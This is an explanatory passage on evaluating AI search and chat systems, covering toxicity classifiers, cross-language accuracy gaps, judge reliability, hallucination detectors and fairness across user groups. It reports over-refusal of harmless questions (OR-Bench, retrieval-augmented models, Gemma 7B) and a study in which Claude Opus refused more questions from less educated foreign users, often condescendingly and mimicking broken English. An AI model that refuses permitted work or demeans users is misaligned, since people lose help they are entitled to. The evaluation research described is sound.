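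As with flagged and unflagged answers, sampling likely and unlikely cases separately and then reweighting the results is usually more efficient. Suppose that 10,000 of the million answers are high-risk because the query contains a slur or the answer cites a forum. The evaluator reads a random 2,000 of these and finds 16 toxic answers, then reads a random 10,000 of the other 990,000 and finds none. Each sampled high-risk answer represents five high-risk answers in the full set, so the estimate is 16 × 5, or 80 toxic answers in the million. Without the weights, the rate would be 16 in 12,000, about 17 times the weighted rate.

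The targeted sample doesn't remove the uncertainty about everything else. By the rule of three, the other 990,000 answers could contain up to 297 toxic ones, far more than the 80 in the estimate. Nor can an evaluator reweight a set of red-team prompts in this way, because nobody knows how much ordinary traffic each prompt represents. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

### Quotation, implied insult and false alarms

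A classifier given only the answer will probably flag a slur quoted at the user's request. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective API also labelled arguments against hate as hateful.

Some quoted or attributed insults should still count as toxic, however. "Many residents say the migrants are parasites" attributes the insult to other people but doesn't challenge it, and the user may only have asked about housing. It helps to have annotators record separately who is speaking, whom the words target, and whether the answer endorses, rejects or just reports them. The evaluator can then exclude quotations that the question called for and count the rest.

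Implied insults cause the opposite error. Perspective API systematically missed hate that depended on background knowledge. Gervais and others tested it on tweets by members of the US Congress that people had coded for political incivility. Its best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that were flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) No threshold worked well because the classifier was measuring something other than political incivility.

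Classifiers can also mislabel harmless text as toxic because of its dialect or subject. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API disproportionately flagged African-American English, reclaimed slurs and content about LGBTQ+ people, while missing some real hate against marginalised groups. Evaluators cannot see these errors in a single overall figure for sensitivity or specificity, so they should measure both rates separately for answers that mention each group.

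A toxicity classifier's errors are especially hard to notice when developers use it both to filter a model's training data and to grade the model's output. If the classifier mistakenly removes most African-American English from the training data, the model may avoid writing in that dialect and then get a good toxicity score from the same classifier.

A small group can bear a large share of the false alarms. If 2% of harmless answers mention a particular minority, and a judge wrongly flags 10% of those but 1% of the others, that 2% of answers will produce 17% of the false alarms. An operator who blocked every flagged answer would also be refusing one in ten harmless questions about that minority. (These rates are invented too.)

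### Refusing harmless questions

A system can get a perfect toxicity score by refusing every question. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines over-refusal as a model's failure to give a helpful response when a safe one is possible. Examples include refusing to describe Harry Potter's criminal history or to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for.

Retrieved passages can cause a model to refuse harmless questions, a problem known as over-refusal. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) paired harmless questions with three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen 1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama's refusals increased with the number of harmful passages and were most common for questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law.

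A real search engine would probably refuse much less often, because four-fifths of the passage sets tested contained at least one harmful passage. The models were also told to use only the passages, so they may have refused some requests because the passages didn't contain the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separate refusals for lack of information from refusals to help with a harmful request. In their tests, random documents led to many refusals for lack of information, which made the models look safer without showing that they were unwilling to help with harmful requests.

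A low harm rate can be misleading when a model also refuses many ordinary questions. In tests by An and colleagues, only about 3% of Gemma 7B's answers with retrieval were unsafe, one of the lowest rates. But it also refused 22.2% of ordinary factual questions, while no other model refused more than 5%.

Maskey and colleagues chose topics such as medicine, finance and cybersecurity, so their results don't show how often models refuse harmless questions about minorities. An evaluator can test this with matched questions, such as one about the history of gay bars in Chicago and one about the history of jazz bars there. The evaluator should first confirm that both questions have safe answers on the web. It is best to report the refusal rate beside the toxicity rate, both overall and for each group, because a change to the filters may improve one rate and worsen the other.

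### Why practitioners write their own tests

Researchers have published many datasets and other tools for measuring representational harm, which includes demeaning a social group, portraying it unfavourably or failing to acknowledge that it exists. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate language model systems, including search engines and chatbots, for such harm. All 12 had run into problems that stopped them from using public tools, and no more than two of them used any one tool.

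The interviews took place in mid-2024. Few of the people invited agreed to take part, so the interviews show what kinds of problem exist but not how common each one is.

All the participants worried about validity. One examined a Jigsaw dataset that was supposed to measure gender bias in hate speech detection, and found that many samples merely contained gendered words. Others found mislabelled examples, which made them doubt the rest of the dataset. Half the participants were uncomfortable using any public datasets, because a model might have been trained on the test data and do well for that reason.

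All 12 participants had also rejected instruments that did not fit their product. For a workplace assistant, a list of racial stereotypes may include few that would come up, and tests of casual conversation may miss the problems that would occur at work. Many participants therefore wrote their own tests from private data. This probably makes the tests more relevant, but outsiders can't check them or compare their results with those for other products.

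A valid and relevant test may still produce a score that people don't know how to use. One participant asked when a score would "become problematic", which is hard to answer without results from comparable systems. Some participants gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce. Participants seldom considered reliability when choosing an instrument, and Harvey and colleagues suspect that most instruments had already failed on validity or relevance before reliability came up.

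## Comparing performance across languages

A system that gives accurate and well-supported answers in English may not do so in Spanish or Zulu. An evaluator can measure the gap by asking the same questions in each language and comparing the scores, but a faulty translation or an inconsistent judge can easily produce a gap as large as a real one.

### The parallel design

In a parallel design, native speakers translate each question or correct a machine translation so that every version asks for the same information in natural wording. The evaluator writes one reference answer per question, submits every version to the system from the same place on the same days, and has coders apply the same rules to all the answers.

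Mistranslated questions can invalidate a comparison between languages. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) describe translation software that turned the company name Future Shop into the Hindi for "shop of the future". A model that fails to recognise the company in the Hindi version has been asked a different question from the original.

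Even good translations can shift the results. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, had two bilingual medical experts review every machine translation. They rated the translations about 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy and changed only 4.8% of the words. But on questions with fixed answers, their revisions moved models' scores by an average of 4.9 percentage points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down. The five commercial models in the test scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in those three languages than in the other six, so bad wording could hide or double a gap of that size.

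*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) traces the failures of an AI agent in ten languages. It estimates that translation defects account for 34.5% of the measured performance gap with English, the automatic checker for 10.1%, and real failures by the model for the remaining 55.4%.

Back-translation, in which the evaluator translates a question back into English and compares it with the original, is a weaker check than review by a native speaker. It catches lost meaning but can miss unnatural wording, because a stilted Amharic sentence may translate back into perfect English. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) relied on back-translation for French and Amharic, and on native speakers for Bangla. Sometimes the most natural wording keeps an English term. A Thai clinician told the *HealMed* team that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai version, so the English is often clearer. Dialect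 matters too, since a Spanish question has to be written in a particular country's Spanish and the results may not hold for speakers of other dialects.

### Separating the causes

If the translations are sound, a gap can still have several causes, which need different remedies.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Few good pages exist in the language | Ask a native speaker to search for the reference answer |
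| The system doesn't find the good pages | Give the model the right page and see whether the gap closes |
| The system favours English sources | Offer the same passage in English and in the user's language |
| The model reads or writes the language badly | Supply the right passage in that language and grade the answer |
| The correct answer depends on the user's location | Fix the location, and write a reference answer for each place |

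Finding the right documents seems to be a large part of the problem, at least for hard research questions. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) tested models on English questions with documents in their original language or in translation. Giving the models the right documents raised accuracy by more than 55 points with the originals and by roughly 65 to 75 points with the translations. Even with the right documents, the models did worse when those documents were translated.

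Both the retriever and the model that writes the answer can favor English. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) measured a retriever's preference by translating documents and recording how far they rose in the ranking, and found scores near the maximum for English. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) tested the models that write answers by giving them relevant and irrelevant documents and varying the language of each. The models cited the relevant document more often when it was in English and the irrelevant one was in another language than when the languages were reversed.

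Retrieving an English page instead of one in the user's language can harm users even when the English page is accurate. In *MLAIRE* (2026), replacing a passage in the user's language with an English passage of the same meaning made the answers less accurate and less likely to be in the user's language. In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) report the share of answers in the right language as a separate score. That seems sensible, because a correct answer in English is useless to someone who can't read English.

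*Where's Waldo?* (2026) gave models Wikipedia articles in English and another language. The language of the question made little difference when only one article contained the fact, but a much larger difference when the articles conflicted. A test set without such conflicts could therefore miss much of the gap between languages.

Models can also fail to combine information from different documents. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) used questions that required facts from two documents. When the documents and the question were in different languages, most errors were wrong facts or imprecise answers rather than bad translations of a correct answer. Replies in the wrong language also became more common for questions in Arabic, Chinese and Russian.

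### English and Spanish answers about elections

ISD's election study is a useful example of a parallel design. The researchers asked about the same ten American states in both languages, so differences in local facts can't explain the results. In June 2026 they put the questions to six models and collected 2,400 responses.

Of these, 1,800 were answers to ordinary questions from voters. The researchers had compiled a full reference answer to each question from official sources. A language model compared every response with the reference and listed possible faults. Seven analysts then decided whether the response was accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated or inaccurate.

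In English, 71% of the responses were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. (One passage gives the gap as 14 points instead of 16.) Outdated or inaccurate responses made up 12% in English and 18% in Spanish, so about 10 of the 16 points came from incomplete answers. The Spanish responses were at least as long as the English ones, but more of them left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot. Some also translated terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices.

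| Model | Accurate and complete in English | In Spanish | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | Below 64% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 |

(The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are calculated from the reported gaps.)

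GPT-5.5 and Gemini were 5 points apart in English but at least 18 points apart in Spanish. Somebody choosing a model on its English score alone would see little difference between them.

Part of the gap may come from whether the models searched the web. Only a third of the responses without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. ISD thinks the models probably hadn't searched when they gave no citations. When they did cite sources, the mix of government, news and other sites was similar in both languages, so the kinds of site cited seem unlikely to explain the gap.

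The other 600 responses were to leading questions about election fraud and similar claims. Here the gap nearly disappeared, with models refuting 91% of the claims in English and 89% in Spanish. But the Spanish responses were less useful. About one in six had no links, compared with 3% in English, and 69% sent the user to an official source, compared with 81% in English.

### The coding check, and some mismatched questions

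The analysts might have coded one language more strictly than the other. To check for this, ISD selected the 25 combinations of state and question with the largest differences between a model's English and Spanish codes. Analysts reviewed all 300 responses side by side, but ISD doesn't report how many codes they changed.

Checking the pairs with the largest differences is a good way to find coding mistakes, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many there are. It also tends to shrink the measured gap, because the analysts would correct false differences without looking for real ones that the original coding had missed. A random sample of pairs would avoid both problems.

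For seven of the 150 ordinary questions, the Spanish version in ISD's published list leaves out part of the English one. For example, one English question asks whether Pennsylvanians can vote by mail and whether they need to request a ballot every year, while the Spanish version asks only the first part. If the coders expected both parts, a full answer to the Spanish question would look incomplete. Assuming the list matches what the researchers asked, this mismatch could explain at most 5 of the 16 points, even if it affected every model's answers to all seven questions.

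The results may overstate typical error rates because the researchers chose states where voting rules had recently changed or were in dispute. They reached five of the models through an API but typed the questions for Muse Spark into Meta's chatbot by hand, which makes it hard to compare with the rest. They asked each question only once.

### Is the gap larger than chance?

With 900 answers per language, each percentage has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, and the gap between the two percentages has a margin of about 4.4 points. That would put the true gap between 12 and 20 points, but only if the 900 answers in each language were independent.

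The six models' results were not independent, because all six answered the same 150 questions and often got the same ones wrong. For example, five of the six gave an outdated deadline for correcting a mismatched ballot signature in Arizona. If the English–Spanish differences of any two models on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average gap is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 times what it would be if the models were independent. The margin of error then grows from 4.4 points to 6.2, which is still much smaller than a gap of 16 points.

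The gap for a single model is much less certain. GPT-5.5 gave 134 complete answers out of 150 in English and 123 in Spanish, a difference of 7.3 percentage points. Treating these as two separate samples gives a margin of error of 7.9 points, so the interval runs from about −0.6 to 15.2 and just includes zero.

But they are not separate samples, since each English question has a Spanish twin. What matters is how many questions the model got right in only one language. Questions it got right in both, or wrong in both, add nothing to the gap. These three patterns all fit the published totals:

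| Right only in English | Right only in Spanish | Same result in both | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 139 | 3.2 to 11.5 points |
| 16 | 5 | 129 | 1.5 to 13.2 points |
| 24 | 13 | 113 | −0.5 to 15.2 points |

The published figures can't show which pattern is right, but ISD offers its data to researchers, who could count the pairs. Evaluators should publish these counts along with the two percentages.

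All six models did worse in Spanish, which makes GPT-5.5's gap more believable. If no model had a real gap and the models were independent, all six would differ in the same direction about 3% of the time. A second English run would also help, because it would show how much results vary without a change of language. If a model gets 10 questions right only in the first English run and 9 only in the second, losing a few in Spanish is very weak evidence of a gap.

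### Problems in every language

In the 2025 BBC and EBU audit of news answers, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and judged more than 3,000 answers. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025) reports that 45% of the answers had significant issues and that this rate held "regardless of language or territory", which may seem to conflict with the finding above. A fifth of all the answers had major accuracy problems.

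DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports that the broadcasters used common questions, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?", and that journalists judged the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. But each broadcaster's journalists judged the answers to their own questions, relying partly on their own expertise. When the language changed, the judges, the country and the local news sources usually changed too.

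DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53% of the answers its journalists reviewed. The assistants may have served DW's audience worse than average, DW's journalists may have been stricter, or the result may be due to chance. If the answers were divided evenly, each broadcaster had about 140, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) aimed to find out whether earlier problems were "isolated or systemic", not to rank languages. It gives strong evidence that the problems were widespread, but there could still be large gaps between languages. With the same kind of data, evaluators could compare broadcasters that share a language, such as the BBC and NPR, to get a rough idea of how much the judges and the country affect the results. Having bilingual journalists judge some answers in each of their languages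 would be better still.

### Smaller languages and health questions

English and Spanish both have a great deal of text online, so the gap between them may be a poor guide to languages that don't. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested five open models on questions in four languages, giving them a Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each question. A classifier checked the answers for words that the passage did not support. For all but the smallest model, it found such words in 1% to 3% of English answers, 4% to 6% of German, 8% to 13% of Danish and 18% to 27% of Icelandic.

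The models had the right passage, so poor retrieval can't explain this pattern, but classifier errors might. Thoresen and Smart warn that the classifier may wrongly flag good answers more often in smaller languages, where its training data was noisier. If it flagged 10% of good Icelandic answers and caught every bad one, a measured rate of 18% would mean a true rate of about 9%. Language models also tend to split Icelandic words into more pieces, which gives the classifier more chances to flag something.

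On the medical questions with fixed answers in *HealMed*, 14 models scored an average of 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English. They scored 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu. *HealMed* grouped Thai with Swahili and Zulu as a lower-resource language, but the drop in Thai was only 6 points, about the same as in Japanese and Chinese. Reporting only the average for each group would have hidden that difference.

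The best models may have no measurable gap on some medical tests. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 171 of 172 exam questions in Spanish and the same number in English. This doesn't contradict the election results, since a settled medical fact is very different from a local deadline that changed last year. A test this easy for the model is also unlikely to reveal a gap.

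These medical tests do not show what a search product gives its users. *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) audited the sources that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews cited for mental health questions. Native speakers translated three of the questions into six languages. English answers to these questions averaged 12.3 citations, compared with 9.2 in the other languages.

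Some answers had no citations at all, which the average doesn't show. ChatGPT cited nothing in 33% of its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana, and in 23% of its Japanese answers. Google cited nothing for 30% of Hindi queries. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 citations in every language, so a lack of pages to cite can't fully explain why ChatGPT and Google gave answers without citations.

About 46% of the citations for Spanish queries led to pages in Spanish or on Spanish-speaking countries' domains, but only 11% were on those countries' domains. Many of the others were translated pages from the US government. Such a page may be much less useful to a Spanish speaker in Bogotá than to one in Boston, particularly if they are asking where to get help with suicidal thoughts. All the annotators were in the United States, which may have influenced the results. To find out what people in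 Colombia see, an evaluator should search from Colombia and use a reference answer that lists Colombian services.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were accurate. Their results for each language other than English also come from just three questions, although they asked each one many times.

### How a judge can create a gap

Suppose that sources support 80% of the claims in both English and a second language. A judge correctly rejects 90% of unsupported claims in both, but it recognises 95% of supported claims in English and only 80% in the other language. Using the formula for observed rates given earlier, the judge would pass:

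English: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 78%

Second language: 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 66%

The judge's errors create a 12-point gap between two equally good sets of answers. Correcting both results with the English error rates widens the gap to 14 points, because the English figure returns to 80% but the other becomes (0.66 − 0.10)/0.85, or about 66%. Correcting each result with its own language's error rates gives 80% for both.

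A judge can hide a real gap too. If sources supported only 65% of claims in the second language, and the judge recognised 95% of those but wrongly passed 45% of the unsupported ones, it would again report 78%. (All these rates are invented.)

A model judge's agreement with human experts can vary by language. *HealMed* compared a model judge's scores with those of medical experts for 45 open-ended answers in each of three languages. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for Thai, 0.56 for Chinese and 0.11 for Japanese. On a five-point scale, the judge's average score was 0.76 points lower than the experts' for Japanese and almost the same as theirs for Thai.

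That is far larger than the gap the judge was supposed to measure, since its scores put the models' Japanese answers at most 0.27 points below their English ones. If the judge was this harsh only in Japanese, the Japanese answers could be as good as the English ones, or better. But the Japanese experts may have been more generous than the Thai ones, and the team had no expert scores for English to compare with.

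*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes similar problems in Indian languages. In one study it reviews, the average kappa between models and people was 0.49 when they chose the better of two answers and 0.31 when they scored answers one at a time. Agreement was especially low for Bengali and Odia.

Simple automatic scoring rules can also be less accurate in languages other than English. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer word for word. When they checked this rule by hand, it was right in more than 95% of cases in English but only about 88% in the other languages, partly because names can have several spellings.

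Evaluators therefore need human labels in every language they compare. To test how language affects the judge, they can also have native speakers translate human-labelled English answers and their sources, then run the judge on both versions. Since the content is the same, any change in the judge's verdicts comes from the language or the translation.

### Do hallucination detectors get worse too?

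Some detectors look for signs that a model is unsure of its answer, without checking any sources. Datta and colleagues tested whether these detectors work less well in languages with little training data. They used four models and five sets of questions in English, German, Hindi and Bengali. Three of the sets were also in Urdu. One type of detector reads the model's internal activity as it answers. The others ask the same question several times and treat inconsistent answers as a warning.

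The models performed much worse in other languages than in English, but the hallucination detectors usually lost little performance. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali, while the AUC of one detector that reads internal activity fell only from 0.79 to about 0.74.

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors are relatively robust. Comparing the detectors' AUC with the models' accuracy somewhat overstates this robustness, because an AUC can hardly fall below 0.5, the level of guessing, while accuracy on open questions can fall to zero. On multiple-choice science questions, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy fell from 61% to about 42% in Bengali and the AUC fell from 0.80 to about 0.66. The models and the detector both lost roughly half of their margin above guessing.

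The detectors also needed training in the language they were used on. When the researchers trained a detector only on English answers about capitals, its AUC averaged 0.80 in English but about 0.56 in Bengali, barely better than guessing. Training on all five languages raised the Bengali figure to about 0.71. An evaluator who applies a detector built for English to Bengali could therefore get almost meaningless results.

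Even a stable AUC doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because it measures only how well a detector ranks answers. If all the detector's scores are higher in Bengali, a cut-off chosen for English will flag too many Bengali answers. Evaluators should choose a separate cut-off for each language and measure the detector's sensitivity and specificity there. Outsiders testing a commercial product usually can't see its internal activity, so they must rely on the repeated-question methods, which performed worse in every language.

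## Comparing performance across groups of people

People who ask the same question in the same language may still get answers of different quality. Studies can examine how answers portray a group, since an answer that demeans disabled people harms them no matter who asked for it. They can also examine how well the system serves users who belong to the group. Giving disabled users worse advice about their lawns harms them even if no answer mentions disability. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) calls fairness to users "first-person fairness".

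Research on fairness in retrieval-augmented generation often compares performance across topics, even when it sounds as if it compares users. In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) had two small models write encyclopedia articles from their titles, with and without retrieved documents. Retrieval raised the average score, which measured overlap with the original article, but it usually widened the gap between popular and obscure topics. For geography articles by Gemma 2, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring popularity groups was 8 points without retrieval and 17 to 21 points with it.

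Some of that gap is probably noise. When Dehghan and McDonald grouped the same articles alphabetically, which should hardly affect quality, the gaps with retrieval were still 9 to 12 points. There were only 144 geography queries, or about 36 per group. Other evaluators could easily check for noise with a similarly arbitrary grouping.

Overall accuracy can also hide changes in fairness. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measures a separate gap for each of nine topics. Its adapted system halved the average size of these gaps while accuracy stayed at about 55%. However, the gap for Southeast Asia was still three times the average.

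### How a system learns who is asking

Users sometimes state their age, nationality or health, and may reveal a name, for example by pasting in a CV. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, according to Eloundou and colleagues. ChatGPT's memory feature can store details that users ask it to remember, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) notes that it can also store details it has inferred.

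Dialect, spelling and location also give clues about the user, and can affect both which pages the system retrieves and how it writes the answer. *Location, Location, Generation* (2026) collected 24,000 ChatGPT search answers while varying the declared location among 15 American cities, and compared the sites cited. It asked every question twice from each city, which shows how much the citations vary when the location stays the same. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) tested 528 baby care and pregnancy queries and found no significant difference between five American cities in how often overviews appeared.

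### What matched prompts can prove

In a matched-prompt test, the evaluator asks the same question twice and changes only the signal of identity, such as the name in the user's profile. If the answers differ by more than they do between repeated runs of the same prompt, the signal caused the difference. The evaluator must repeat each prompt because Balachandran and colleagues found that scores for subcategories of questions could vary by 1% to 4% between identical runs of some models.

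This design doesn't measure the whole gap between real groups, because they also ask different questions. Suppose a system gets 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, whoever asks. If 80% of one group's questions are easy, that group gets 84% right answers. If only 40% of another group's are, it gets 72%. A matched test would correctly find that identity has no effect, but the second group would still be getting worse service. (The rates are invented.)

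Evaluators therefore need a sample of each group's own questions as well. The matched test helps to explain any gap they find there.

### Users described as less educated or foreign

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. In one, a man called Alexei says in imperfect English that he comes from a Russian village and likes fishing and old cars. In another, a Harvard-educated neuroscientist describes her research and violin playing.

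The three models tested, Claude Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old. Claude Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a user biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused fewer than 2% in both cases. Of the examined refusals from Claude to less educated users, 43.7% contained condescending or mocking language. Some of Claude's responses imitated broken English.

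Education and nationality had a much larger effect together than separately. These are Claude's scores on a set of science questions, on which it got 95.6% right with no biography:

| | American | Iranian |
|---|---|---|
| More educated | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Less educated | 91.7% | 69.3% |

Less education lowered the score by 2.4 points for the American user and by 25.5 points for the Iranian user. An evaluator who compared only educated users would have found no penalty for being Iranian.

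However, the size of the effect depends on the biography. With a different set of biographies in the same study, less educated Iranians got about 80% instead of 69%. One biography can't represent a whole group, so evaluators should write many for each group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. Some refusals may have had more to do with the change of subject than with the user's identity. When one user with a Russian village background asked about ovulation, Claude replied that the question was unrelated to the interests he had mentioned.

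Comparing each biography with no biography can also mislead. Llama 3 scored 88.7% on the science questions with no biography, 74.3% with the less educated American's and 67.4% with the educated American's. Six other biographies of educated people, adapted from those of real PhD students, didn't lower its score, so the last drop was probably caused by the content or wording of that biography rather than the user's education. Comparing two biographies that differ in a single trait is fairer.

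### Names

OpenAI's 2024 study used a weaker signal of the user's group and more realistic questions. Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT Plus subscribers and generated new answers to them, changing only the user's name. The names were typical of women or men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments showed no statistically significant difference in quality by gender or race in a random sample of GPT-4o mini's answers.

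The researchers also looked for stereotypes. Suppose a model suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse will happen. The researchers therefore subtracted the second rate from the first, which in this case gives zero.

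The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on random chats for every model tested. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and above 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, so an average over all chats can hide a high rate in one kind of task.

When GPT-4o, the judge, was given the group for each answer, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender, but only 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names, so the results for race are less reliable.

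These findings are compatible with the biography study. A first name reveals much less than a paragraph about village life, and most chats give a model little opportunity to use it. The name-swap study also covered only each chat's opening message, and swapping names can't detect differences in how groups write or what they ask about.

### Dialect and spelling

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used software to rewrite questions in six varieties of English. The software can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". On yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-4o mini was right 87.7% of the time in standard American English, 85.8% in African American English and 84.6% in Singaporean English.

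The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a loss of up to 20%, because it counts only the questions that a model got right in standard English. The small model Gemma 2B had the largest drop, on the four-option multiple-choice exam MMLU. It got 21.6% of those questions wrong in Singaporean English, but it scored 34.1% on the full exam in both. This score is not far above guessing, so rewording a question turned some lucky right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones. Counting only the losses will therefore almost always produce a gap. Pan and colleagues argue that the losses matter because they show a model failing on questions it can answer, but evaluators should publish the gains too.

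A matched test also has to use the same questions on both sides. GPT-4o mini appears to score 6.1 points lower on MMLU in Chicano English than in standard English, but the standard English score includes thousands of questions that the Chicano English rules left unchanged, and the Chicano English score leaves them out. Only 4.8% of the model's right answers became wrong when the questions were rewritten, so the loss on the same questions can't be more than 4.8 points.

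Rule-based rewriting may understate the problem, because real speech differs from standard English in more ways than the rules cover. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports average drops of 15.5% on MMLU's social science questions and 18.2% on its humanities questions for African American English. That study used both different models and a different rewriting method, so the method may explain only part of the difference in results.

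Another approach is to start with text by real speakers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a model to translate 17,479 tweets into standard English and then back into African American English. If a system treats the original and the back-translation alike but treats the standard version differently, the difference is less likely to come from a change of meaning in translation. The sentiment labels for the original and the standard version differed in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Tweets are not search queries, though. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used recorded conversations to get closer to how people might address a chatbot.

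### Retrieval can widen the gap

A search system can fail to find the right page for an unusually worded query, and the model may then write a worse answer. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) rewrote queries to be less formal, less readable, more polite or less grammatical. On one set of questions, performance fell by an average of 22.5% with retrieval and 10.8% without it.

Retrieval quality dropped most for informal queries, by 40%. But the informal versions were about 14 tokens longer on average, because they contained phrases such as "I'm kinda curious!", so some of the drop may be due to length rather than informality. A control version with the same number of extra words in formal English would help to separate the two effects.

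Dialect has a similar effect on health searches. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) tested six retrievers on matched questions, and all of them ranked the page with the answer lower when the question was in African American Language. All six also did worse in a second test with naturally worded questions, which differed in content as well as dialect, and the difference was statistically significant for five.

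An evaluator who controls the system should save the retrieved pages for both versions of each question. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Oliveira, Silva and Fontão, 2025) did this with three small models, so the retriever could be checked separately from the model. Adding 21 demographic cues to the inputs changed up to a third of the outputs, but the task was classifying sentiment, so that rate doesn't apply to search answers.

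Outsiders usually see only a system's answers, but they can still run matched tests. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, by typing in prompts and labelling whether each response was unsure or incorrect.

### Stored history

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) reports a study of 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each person pasted 13 prompts into their own account. Answers varied much more across these accounts than through the API. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but 35% of the time in people's accounts.

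This is good evidence that API tests miss some of what users see, but it doesn't show that any group gets worse answers. Variation between users can be harmless, and the consumer products may differ from the API in ways unrelated to personal history. New accounts with no history would be a useful control.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested the effect of conversation history more directly. The study placed real conversations, from a dataset of 1,396 people, before identical questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and salaries. A doctor confirmed that the right answer to each medical question did not depend on the user's identity, yet Llama 3's answers differed significantly between Black and White users on nearly half of the 102 medical questions.

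Chance alone would produce only about five such differences, so the effect is probably real, but it may be small. The test measured the probability of answering "yes", so even a slight shift could count as a difference. The researchers also chose the medical questions each model was least certain about. The average salary differences were at most a little over $400.

The cause of the differences is also unclear. The earlier conversations contained opinions and topics as well as clues to identity, and some participants may have stated their identity outright. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so a difference that looks racial could come from a regional variety of English.

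### Gap, ratio and worst group

As the healthcare example earlier showed, the absolute gap between two groups' rates can give a different impression from the ratio of those rates. The worst-group score, which is the result for whichever group fares worst, can disagree with both. Here are two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, group 1 | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong answers, group 2 | 20% | 48% |
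| Absolute gap | 10 points | 8 points |
| Ratio of wrong answers (group 2 / group 1) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Ratio of right answers (group 2 / group 1) | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Worst group's error rate | 20% | 48% |

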